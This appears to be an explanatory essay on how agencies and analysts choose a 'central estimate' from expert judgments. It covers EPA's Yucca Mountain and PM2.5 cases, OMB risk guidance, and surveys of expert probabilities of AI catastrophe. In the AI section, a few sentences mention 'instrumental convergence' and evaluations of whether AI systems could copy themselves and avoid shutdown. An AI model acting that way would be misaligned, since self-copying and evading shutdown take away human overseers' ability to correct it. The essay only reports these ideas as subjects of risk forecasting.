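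EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) proposed a second limit of 350 millirem for the period from 10,000 to 1 million years. DOE would compare the median of its projections with this limit, but would still compare the arithmetic mean with the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years. EPA argued for the median because projections over such long periods are very uncertain, and a few extreme results can pull the mean far above most of the others.

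Opponents thought EPA had chosen the statistic to get the repository approved. The State of Nevada (2005) called the change "statistical gerrymandering." The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which opposes nuclear power, pointed to an earlier DOE assessment in which the simulated doses at the time of the peak had a mean of about 600 millirem a year and a median of about 200. The repository would therefore have met a limit of 350 only if EPA used the median. NIRS also quoted the physician Robert Gould, who objected that a median places no upper limit on the doses in the worse half of the simulations.

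Gould's objection is statistically correct. If the doses in that assessment were lognormally distributed, about 35 percent of the simulations would have exceeded 350 millirem even though the median was well below it, and 5 percent would have exceeded about 2,300 millirem. The choice of statistic alone could therefore have decided whether the repository passed, although this doesn't prove that EPA chose the median for that reason.

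In the final rule of October 2008, EPA adopted the arithmetic mean for the whole million years and reduced the later limit from 350 millirem to 100. It gave three reasons for using the mean. First, the academy had recommended that "the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison" with the standard. Second, a single, unconditional statistic for all periods was straightforward. Third, the mean was consistent with EPA's general standards for nuclear waste and with their use at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. These reasons are mostly legal and practical. EPA did not withdraw its concern about extreme results, but a median would have been hard to defend in court because the law tied EPA to the academy's advice.

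EPA instead allowed for the growing uncertainty by setting a limit more than six times higher after 10,000 years than before. It argued that projections so far ahead indicate how well a repository would work but are not predictions. Accounting for uncertainty in the limit resembles Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to keep caution out of the estimate and put it openly into the decision, although EPA used the uncertainty to justify a looser limit. The projections that NIRS cited would have failed the final rule on either statistic, but DOE's license application of June 2008 relied on a newer assessment.

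A mean also depends on which events the analyst includes. EPA let DOE leave out any event with a yearly probability below 1 in 100 million, which is a 1 percent chance over a million years. Some commenters wanted a cutoff of 1 in 10 billion, because the period had become a hundred times longer. Others wanted no cutoff, since multiplying an event's effects by its probability would already reduce its influence. EPA replied that events below its cutoff are too speculative. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion would probably not have happened in Earth's 4.6-billion-year history. The rocks at Yucca Mountain are only 10 to 12 million years old, too young to provide evidence for estimating so small a chance.

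EPA's reply is reasonable about evidence, but the commenters were right about the arithmetic of an average. An event just below the cutoff that left people with a dose of 5,000 millirem in every later year would have nearly a 1 percent chance of having happened by the end of the million years. It would then add almost 50 millirem to the mean, nearly half the limit, but would barely change the median. DOE's mean is therefore the expected dose from only the events on its list. The lowest volcanic estimate is below the cutoff and the highest is a hundred times the cutoff, so an analyst has to weigh the experts' estimates against each other before deciding whether volcanoes belong on the list. For those two estimates alone, the arithmetic mean is about 5 in 10 million and the geometric mean of odds is about 2 in 100 million, both high enough to keep volcanoes on the list.

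### Deaths from fine particles

EPA had far more data on fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5 because they are no more than 2.5 micrometers across. Several studies had followed large groups of people for years and found higher death rates where the air was dirtier, but experts disagreed about how to interpret these studies. To estimate how many lives a stricter standard would save, EPA needed to know how much the death rate changes when the average PM2.5 concentration changes by one microgram per cubic meter.

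The consulting firm Industrial Economics ran a pilot elicitation for EPA and reported on it in 2004. The experts' medians ranged from about zero to a 0.7 percent rise in yearly non-accidental deaths for each additional microgram. In a population with a million such deaths a year, that means between almost no extra deaths and 7,000. According to EPA's task force, the estimates varied mostly because the experts disagreed about how uncertain the long-term studies were, whether the particles caused the deaths, and what shape the dose-response curve had. The results included a combined distribution as well as the individual ones. Mansfield's *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (2004) summarized outside reviewers' comments on the study for EPA.

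The full study followed in 2006 with twelve experts, each of whom gave a probability distribution for the effect on deaths. This time EPA showed the twelve distributions separately, to preserve the range of opinion on the panel, and calculated the benefits of cleaner air under each one. The task force later argued more generally that when experts differ because they read the evidence differently, knowing why they differ can be more useful than an average, which can hide those reasons.

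An average could hide experts' uncertainty about whether fine particles cause deaths. One expert might think there is a 60 percent chance that the particles cause no deaths, and a 40 percent chance that each microgram raises the death rate by 1 percent. That expert's median is zero and the mean is 0.4 percent. If a colleague is sure that the effect is 0.4 percent, their pooled mean is also 0.4 percent, even though the two would disagree about whether to spend money on more research into cause. A reader who saw only the medians might think that the first expert considered the particles harmless.

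Separate results also let a reader apply Keith's test. If a standard's benefits exceed its costs under all twelve distributions, EPA doesn't need to decide which expert is right. If the answer changes from one expert to another, the policy maker has to weigh the twelve central estimates herself, and she may not say how she did it.

### EPA's white paper and Morgan's review

EPA set up its Expert Elicitation Task Force in 2005. In his slides *Challenges for Policy Makers and Practitioners*, Robert Hetes, one of the task force's leaders, linked the growing use of elicitation to a wider interest in probabilistic assessments. The task force's white paper of August 2011 offers advice and is not official EPA policy. It says many decision makers want "a single unambiguous result," but recommends deciding case by case whether to give them one. An agency that does combine the judgments should still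 publish the individual ones, explain its formula, and show how the result changes under other formulas and when it leaves out each expert in turn.

The task force thought combining experts' results might be rational for estimating a project's costs or the expected value of an action. It thought separate results might be better for the health benefits of a proposed regulation. These two views conflict, because a benefit-cost analysis of a regulation estimates the expected value of an action. An agency can follow both by publishing each expert's result along with a pooled mean for the benefit-cost analysis. This would also fit the SDWA principle of reporting a central estimate with its bounds.

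The white paper also discusses whether to combine the experts' answers before or after putting them through a model. Suppose a chemical damages the kidneys only above 30 micrograms per liter, and two experts estimate the concentration in a town's water at 10 and 40. Averaging the estimates first gives 25, which suggests no damage and hides the danger that one expert sees. Running the model on each estimate and then averaging the results gives a 50 percent chance of damage. The task force usually preferred to combine the judgments first, since those are what the experts gave. It made an exception for experts who knew the model and might have shaped their answers to fit it.

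Panels are usually small, so the choice of formula matters more. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, EPA may need OMB's clearance to put identical questions to more than nine people, so the task force suggested nine as a convenient maximum. It recommended naming the experts but allowed EPA to keep each one's answers anonymous to encourage frankness. Cooke had argued that accountability requires a name next to each judgment. Anonymity protects experts whose employers dislike their answers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an outlying estimate came from someone with a conflict of interest.

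According to the task force, elicitation works best when experts have evidence but don't agree on how to interpret it, as with fine particles. It is unnecessary when data are abundant and experts broadly agree, and it may not be worth doing when they know too little to form a judgment. An elicitation records what experts believe and does not produce new measurements.

Morgan was more insistent on this last point. In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he described elicitation as a search for "carefully reasoned judgments" and warned against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. His review *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) discusses when combining judgments makes sense, experts' tendency to be overconfident, and the need to test and revise the questions before an interview. Morgan objected to expressing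 uncertainty only in words such as "likely", so he wanted numbers where experts could support them. But he also separated topics on which some people know enough to make an informed prediction from topics on which nobody does. A panel of distinguished scientists can supply probabilities for either kind, and an analyst can't tell from any of the four formulas which kind she has.

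## Attempts to define the central estimate, 2006 to 2026

The phrase "central estimate" still had no definition after the agencies finished their guidelines in 2002. OMB offered one in its *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006), which would have set minimum standards for nearly every risk assessment that a federal agency made public. OMB withdrew the bulletin the following year, after outside reviewers objected to its treatment of central estimates, among other things.

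### OMB's definition

OMB accepted three kinds of figure as a central estimate:

1. "the mean or average of the distribution";
2. a number that combines estimates based on different assumptions, "weighted by their relative plausibility";
3. "any estimate judged to be most representative of the distribution".

It added that the figure should "neither understate nor overstate the risk" and should give readers the expected risk. In a later passage, it said it used "central" and "expected" as synonyms.

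These statements conflict, because the expected risk is always a mean, but an analyst could reasonably judge the median or the mode most representative. The conflict is sharpest when experts favor different models. Suppose scientists see a 70 percent chance that a chemical is harmless below some threshold, so that tap water poses no risk, and a 30 percent chance that risk is proportional to dose, which makes the lifetime risk 1 in 10,000. The mean is 3 in 100,000, while the median and the mode are both zero. An agency could publish either figure and cite OMB's definition.

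OMB leaned toward the mean. Where agencies were seriously unsure which model was right, it suggested a weighted average of the models' results, and it thought formal probability judgments from qualified experts could help. The weighted average amounts to the arithmetic mean, one of the pooling formulas, but OMB did not explain how to weight the experts. It also put the definition in the explanatory part of the document. The standards themselves called for "central or expected estimates", which suggests a central estimate could differ from an expected one.

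The bulletin was clearer about when a range must accompany the central estimate. Any assessment that quantified a risk had to give a range of plausible estimates, even a screening assessment if there was scientific uncertainty or variability. If an assessment would support the analysis of a regulation, the range had to include a central or expected estimate whenever possible. When estimates were uncertain, an influential assessment had to highlight the central, high-end and low-end estimates together. Where appropriate, it also had to describe the uncertainty fully enough for readers to see the median, mean, mode and outer percentiles. This last requirement would have made the muddled definition much less important, because readers who can see the whole distribution can choose the statistic they need.

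Supporters liked the move away from upper bounds. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors less regulation, welcomed "the use of central estimates—rather than worst case scenarios" in its *Public Comment Regarding Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006). The Center for Progressive Reform, which wanted OMB to drop the bulletin, found the terms "central" and "expected" confusing, according to *OMB and Risk Assessment* (Copeland, 2008), a history written for Congress. James Hammitt, a Harvard risk analyst, said in Government Executive's *OMB seeks feedback on risk assessment guidelines* (2006) that the required estimates could be difficult to produce for rare toxic chemicals, because studies of those often extrapolate from laboratory animals.

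### The National Research Council's objections

OMB had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the draft. The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) agreed with OMB that a single estimate is sometimes misleading. But its committee thought agencies could not apply the words "central", "expected" and "plausible" as OMB had used them.

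The committee called it misleading to treat "central" and "expected" as synonyms, because a central estimate could also be a median, a geometric or harmonic mean, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values.

The committee also asked which distribution the estimate was supposed to be the center of. OMB had not specified whether the distribution in its definition described uncertainty about the true risk or variability among people, and appeared to suggest averaging over both at once. The committee described an assessor who puts the population's mean exposure into a dose-response model and calls the result the central risk. That seems reasonable if exposures are symmetrical around a single peak, but may not be if they are skewed.

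For example, suppose nine people in ten take in 1 unit of a contaminant and the tenth takes in 11, and that risk rises with the square of the dose, with 1 unit carrying a risk of 1. The mean exposure is 2 units, which gives a "central" risk estimate of 4. But the mean risk across the ten people is 13, and the typical person's risk is 1.

Public health programs often aim to protect children, the elderly and the sick, and the committee worried that emphasizing central estimates would hide the risks to these groups. This criticism of the bulletin's emphasis is fair, but it doesn't apply to the SDWA principles, which require an estimate for each "specific" population. An agency can give one central estimate for infants and another for adults. The committee accepted that a mean would be suitable if it was the mean for the vulnerable group.

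The 2007 committee took its advice on competing models from the council's 1994 report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. The 1994 committee had warned that combining different models into one estimate could produce "misleading and perhaps meaningless hybrid risk estimates". It had also written that it is not in society's interest to average fundamentally different predictions "without considering the effects of each prediction on the decision that it leads to". The 2007 committee quoted this sentence in full in its discussion, but left out the condition about decisions when it summarized its verdict on OMB's standards. The omission makes the sentence appear to rule out all averaging of models, when the full version is close to Keith's advice that analysts should carry each expert's view through to the decision before they consider combining them.

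The committee's other argument about models was that it would be unwise to mandate methods that scientists had not yet standardized. It sorted techniques for handling uncertainty into those that scientists had standardized, those in use without general agreement, and those still in research. It put expert judgment in the middle group, since nuclear safety studies had combined experts' answers with both equal and performance-based weights. But it described methods for averaging models with expert weights as "a research program rather than a body of applicable techniques". Although OMB had said only that such an average "may also be informative", the proposed standards required influential assessments to disclose the relative plausibility of different models. Agencies would therefore have had to produce something like weights even if they never calculated an average.

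The committee's remaining objection matters most for risks with little or no record of past cases. OMB wanted influential assessments to provide a numerical distribution of the uncertainty "where feasible". The committee replied that analysts can often produce such a distribution, but its values may not be very accurate. It added that OMB had not explained how to determine feasibility, and asked whether studies with unwelcome results might face a higher standard. A central estimate does not reasonably represent a distribution that is strongly skewed or has two peaks. The committee also noted earlier warnings that a "central estimate" may have little meaning when a model extrapolates from high doses to low ones.

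The committee's history of nuclear safety shows that a calculation can help find weaknesses in a system even when its final number isn't trustworthy. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission studied large releases of radiation from a power plant and concluded that nobody knew "or will ever know the exact magnitude of this low probability". Engineers later learned to estimate such probabilities by breaking an accident into a sequence of component failures, and the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 applied this method to whole plants. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not consider the study's estimates of overall accident risk reliable, although it credited the study with making reactor safety more rational and identifying many possible accident sequences.

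NASA's history also offers an argument against withholding numbers. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, the agency considered numerical safety goals but did not adopt them, saying at the time that managers would treat the figures as absolute. The inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster brought out another reason, that early estimates of catastrophic failure were high enough to threaten the space program politically. An agency that leaves out a central estimate because the distribution is too uncertain may be right, but the same explanation can protect an agency from an embarrassing result.

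According to Copeland, the committee found the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that OMB withdraw it. The committee advised that OMB set general principles and the agencies write the technical guidance. It did not offer its own definition to replace OMB's.

### What the 2007 memorandum kept

OMB withdrew the bulletin on September 19, 2007. The head of OIRA and a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued memorandum M-07-24 in its place. The memorandum, *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays, 2007), restated principles from 1995 and added references to newer guidance.

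They quoted both halves of the SDWA principles, including "the expected risk or central estimate of risk", and noted that agencies had adopted or adapted them. They dropped OMB's definition, the statement that "central" and "expected" mean the same thing, the advice to average competing models, and the rule that influential assessments must highlight a central estimate.

Dudley and Hays kept the advice on ranges in a softer form. They warned that a single estimate may give "a false sense of precision", and wrote that expert panels agree on the need for a range of plausible estimates whenever an agency quantifies a risk. For this they cited the National Research Council's review, which supported ranges but added that the difficulty lay in defining "plausible", a term the memorandum doesn't define.

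In another footnote they quoted a separate council report from 2007, on environmental models, which objected to reducing a large study with many sources of uncertainty to one number or even one probability distribution. According to that report, such a summary hides which assumptions matter and leaves analysts to make a choice that belongs to policy makers. A central estimate has this fault when it is published alone, but not when it is published next to the results of each model, because policy makers can then see what the analysts averaged and can reject the weights.

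The memorandum describes its principles as goals, so it gave agencies less reason to revise their guidelines than the bulletin would have. The wording of the SDWA principles returned to what it had been in 2002.

### The 2016 chemicals law

In June 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law under which EPA regulates industrial chemicals. The amendments require EPA to make its science-based decisions about testing, new chemicals and existing chemicals "in a manner consistent with the best available science" and to base them on the weight of the scientific evidence. EPA must consider how relevant and well documented the information is, how far its variability and uncertainty have been evaluated, and whether it has been independently verified or peer reviewed.

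The language resembles the SDWA science clause, but the amendments do not require EPA to report an expected risk or central estimate, or upper and lower bounds. They make peer review one of the factors EPA considers rather than part of the definition of acceptable science, which is closer to EPA's own 2002 version of the principles than to the 1996 Act. In a 2017 rule on its procedures, EPA defined "best available science" partly in words from the SDWA's science clause, but took none from its list of disclosures.

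The difference in purpose may explain the omission. Before restricting an existing chemical, EPA must decide, without considering costs, whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, including to especially exposed or susceptible groups. A high-end estimate for the most exposed workers is often enough to decide that. For a drinking-water standard, EPA also needs an expected number of illnesses for its benefit-cost determination. But EPA must consider costs and benefits when it later writes a rule to control the chemical, so it needs an expected value then too.

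EPA's evaluations under the amended law often report risks for "central tendency" and "high-end" exposures, typically the 50th and 95th percentiles among the people exposed. These terms describe how exposure varies from person to person. EPA often multiplies both exposures by a cancer potency that is an upper confidence limit, so the "central tendency" result is a cautious estimate of the risk to a person with median exposure, not the middle of the plausible risks.

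### Circular A-4

Circular A-4, OMB's instructions for analyzing the benefits and costs of major regulations, comes closest to a government-wide definition of the central estimate. The 2003 version says that an agency's "best estimates" of benefits and costs are usually their average or expected values. It tells agencies to generally assume "risk neutrality", which means valuing an uncertain outcome at its average, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. An agency may assume something else if it explains why.

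This favors the mean over the median and the mode when an agency adds up benefits, in line with Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice. The mean is the default for comparing benefits with costs. But OMB also asks agencies in A-4 to summarize the distribution with measures of central tendency, and it gives both the mean and the median as examples, so it doesn't regard the mean as the only central figure.

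For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The agency can use computer simulation, expert judgment or both. OMB gives the Delphi method as an example of expert judgment. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. OMB doesn't specify a formula for pooling the final answers.

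Under A-4, if fundamental scientific disagreement or ignorance prevents an agency from constructing a defensible probability distribution, the agency should describe the benefits and costs under several plausible scenarios, with the evidence and assumptions behind each. It may then have no expected value to report. In the 2006 bulletin, OMB instead suggested averaging the models when an agency was unsure which one was right. A-4's approach is more cautious, but it includes no test for when a disagreement is too fundamental for probabilities, so analysts have to judge that themselves.

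OMB replaced the circular in November 2023 with a longer version that gave agencies more room to account for people's aversion to risk. According to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*, an archived list of its guidance, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to ordinary final rules only from January 1, 2025. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The instruction to assume risk neutrality therefore applies again.

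### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including being "communicative of error and uncertainty". The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* notes that agencies must also acknowledge uncertainties and be open about the assumptions they use. None of the nine qualities concerns which figure an agency should report when estimates differ.

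Another passage, on the old dispute over upper bounds, says agencies should rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the decision. This discourages worst-case estimates, but it does not ensure that agencies report the expected risk, and for some hazards it moves their estimates further from it. Suppose a new product has a 98 percent chance of killing 10 people and a 2 percent chance of killing 10,000. The expected number of deaths is about 210, and 200 of them come from the unlikely case. An analyst who dropped that case as too improbable would report 10. The exception for pertinent assumptions should allow her to keep it, since it accounts for nearly all of the expected harm, but she would have to defend the 2 percent probability.

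The order gave OSTP 30 days to issue guidance, which it did in June 2025. *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*, a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, explains that agencies then had to update their science policies promptly and report to OSTP within 60 days. An agency could do this without changing its version of the SDWA principles, because those already call for reporting uncertainties and contrary studies. EPA's version still has its 2002 wording.

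### No settled meaning

"Central estimate" therefore has no settled federal definition. The Safe Drinking Water Act uses the phrase without explaining it, OMB abandoned its one attempt to define it for all agencies, and Congress left it out of the 2016 chemicals law. An agency that compares a regulation's benefits with its costs should normally use the mean, provided it can defend the probabilities behind it. Outside that analysis, it can choose another statistic. EPA could report the median as its central estimate of a contaminant's risk and use the much higher mean in its economic analysis. Both figures would be consistent with OMB's guidance, and readers could tell them apart only if EPA named the statistic each time.

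## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and the central estimates they give

Every published probability of an AI catastrophe is someone's judgment, because there are no past cases to count, and the estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero.

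The surveys also cover different outcomes, so their medians are not directly comparable. Some cover an AI catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity, and others cover extinction. The largest series groups extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but lose control of their future.

### What AI researchers answered

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to a Hungarian news account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses after removing people invited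 by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

The general question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also combined the answers of 1,489 respondents to three versions of the question, and the mean was 18.2 percent. About 51 percent of these respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

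Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent, with some answers as high as 100. The mean comes mostly from the more worried half of respondents. A quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less and another quarter between 1 and 10, so the lower half can contribute at most 2.75 percentage points to the mean. The other 15 or so points must come from the upper half, whose average is therefore at least about 31 percent.

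*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous survey, which 2,778 researchers took in October 2023. Among the 1,321 who got the general question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that these answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points and that the middle 90 percent of them ran from zero to 70 percent.

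Between the two surveys, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share of them change their answers. The new median only just reached 10 percent. It would have been lower if 49 percent of respondents in the combined data, rather than 51 percent, had answered 10 percent or more.

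Older surveys used a different question, about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which also cites a median of 2 percent for another team's similar question.

A 10 percent response rate could bias the results if researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared how likely different groups were to respond and found few large differences. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could compare only traits known before anyone replied, which did not include worry about AI.

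### Forecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions. Its ninth round ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The question was about an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths.

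Each forecaster answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
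| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute calls the difference roughly fivefold. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the figure in the rapid scenario is more than twelve times the figure in the slow one. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The institute's summary doesn't include means or any measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell how many experts gave estimates far above the median.

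Combining the two columns into one overall probability would require the chance of each scenario. The institute's first report on the panel gave a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of events. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow can still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid. Readers noticed the mistake and the institute corrected its report, as comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show. Even with the right chance for each scenario, a reader could not average the medians, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.

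The institute had asked about a catastrophe of the same size four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. Prizes rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results: the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers had hoped the two groups would converge after hearing each other's reasons, but the groups mostly did not.

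The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller, later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk, to find out why. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 percent to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much toward the other.

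The table sets the main results side by side.

| Respondents and date | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | The same | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 10% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2100 | 2% | – |
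| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 2% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Concerned participants, 2024 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | – |
| Sceptics, 2024 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% | – |

### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 survey tested the effect of wording by giving different researchers different versions of the question. One version added a 100-year deadline and had a median of 5 percent, the same as the general question, and a mean of 14.4 percent. Another asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely from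 that cause than from all causes combined. Naming a mechanism apparently made the danger easier to imagine. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the loss-of-control version was the only one of four variants with a median above 5 percent.

The researchers' forecasts of AI progress are similarly inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, they gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not fully understand the 56-year gap.

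The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the question does. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of 1 in some number, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and answering in percentages steers them toward whole numbers. The surveys of AI researchers use percentages. The distortion is probably smaller for researchers because they are more numerate than the general public, but their many round answers suggest that some remains.

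Differing definitions of catastrophe explain some estimates that otherwise look alarming or contradictory. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks exceeded 10 percent. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. The institute's panel used a death threshold more than 800 times higher and no financial threshold, and put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent or less.

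The same panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. The superforecasters were thus slightly more confident than the AI experts that AI would do serious harm, though in 2022 they were far less worried about catastrophe and extinction. They seem to doubt that serious harm would escalate to hundreds of millions of deaths.

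Forecasters must also decide whether to account for future government action. A commenter on Hanania's article said that some optimistic forecasters surely assume governments will ban or curb the technology. In the institute's 2026 round, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a catastrophe could happen. A low estimate that depends on regulation is not an argument against regulation. An agency estimating the benefit of a new rule would need the probability of catastrophe without that rule, which most surveys do not collect.

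Individual estimates often come with a stated condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent with no stated deadline. Both had chosen to speak publicly. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers the interviews Irving took part in and notes that the organizers found participants through their own contacts and that safety researchers were overrepresented.

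Selection can shift survey results considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among people at a Harvard event on AI risk, who were surveyed before it began with a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, but selection is not the only possible cause of the result. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank, and AI had advanced for more than two years. Among 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk who answered a survey in February 2026, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent.

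### Why the experts disagree

Some of the disagreement could arise because some experts know the arguments better than others. In the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts that contrasted Yampolskiy with LeCun, many highly skilled machine learning specialists had had little contact with the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with very different goals would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The experts fell broadly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control.

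This fits the view that experts would worry more if they knew more, but it also fits the view that people who find the danger implausible do not bother to read about it. The 2024 collaboration was much smaller but is better evidence on this point. Its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their minds, so ignorance cannot have been the main cause of their low estimates.

The participants in that project also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown without human help. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point, so near-term facts seemed to matter little to the disagreement. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much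 closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly such things could happen and whether society would have time to respond.

The 2026 panel's forecasts also suggest that beliefs about the speed of AI progress account for some of the disagreement. The median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent if progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave about the same probabilities in 2022. The people and circumstances were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that beliefs about speed account for more of the disagreement than the small effect of the 2024 questions would imply.

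Experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert expressed, and about half from differences between experts. So even if someone could identify the best expert on the panel, a great deal of uncertainty would typically remain. This result covers all the panel's questions about AI progress, and the split for catastrophe alone could be quite different.

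Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A researcher can put a 10 percent chance on disaster and still be more concerned about something more immediate.

### Ten invented experts

This example uses ten invented experts to show how the choice of formula affects the central estimate when opinions are this far apart. The experts give the following probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

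0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%

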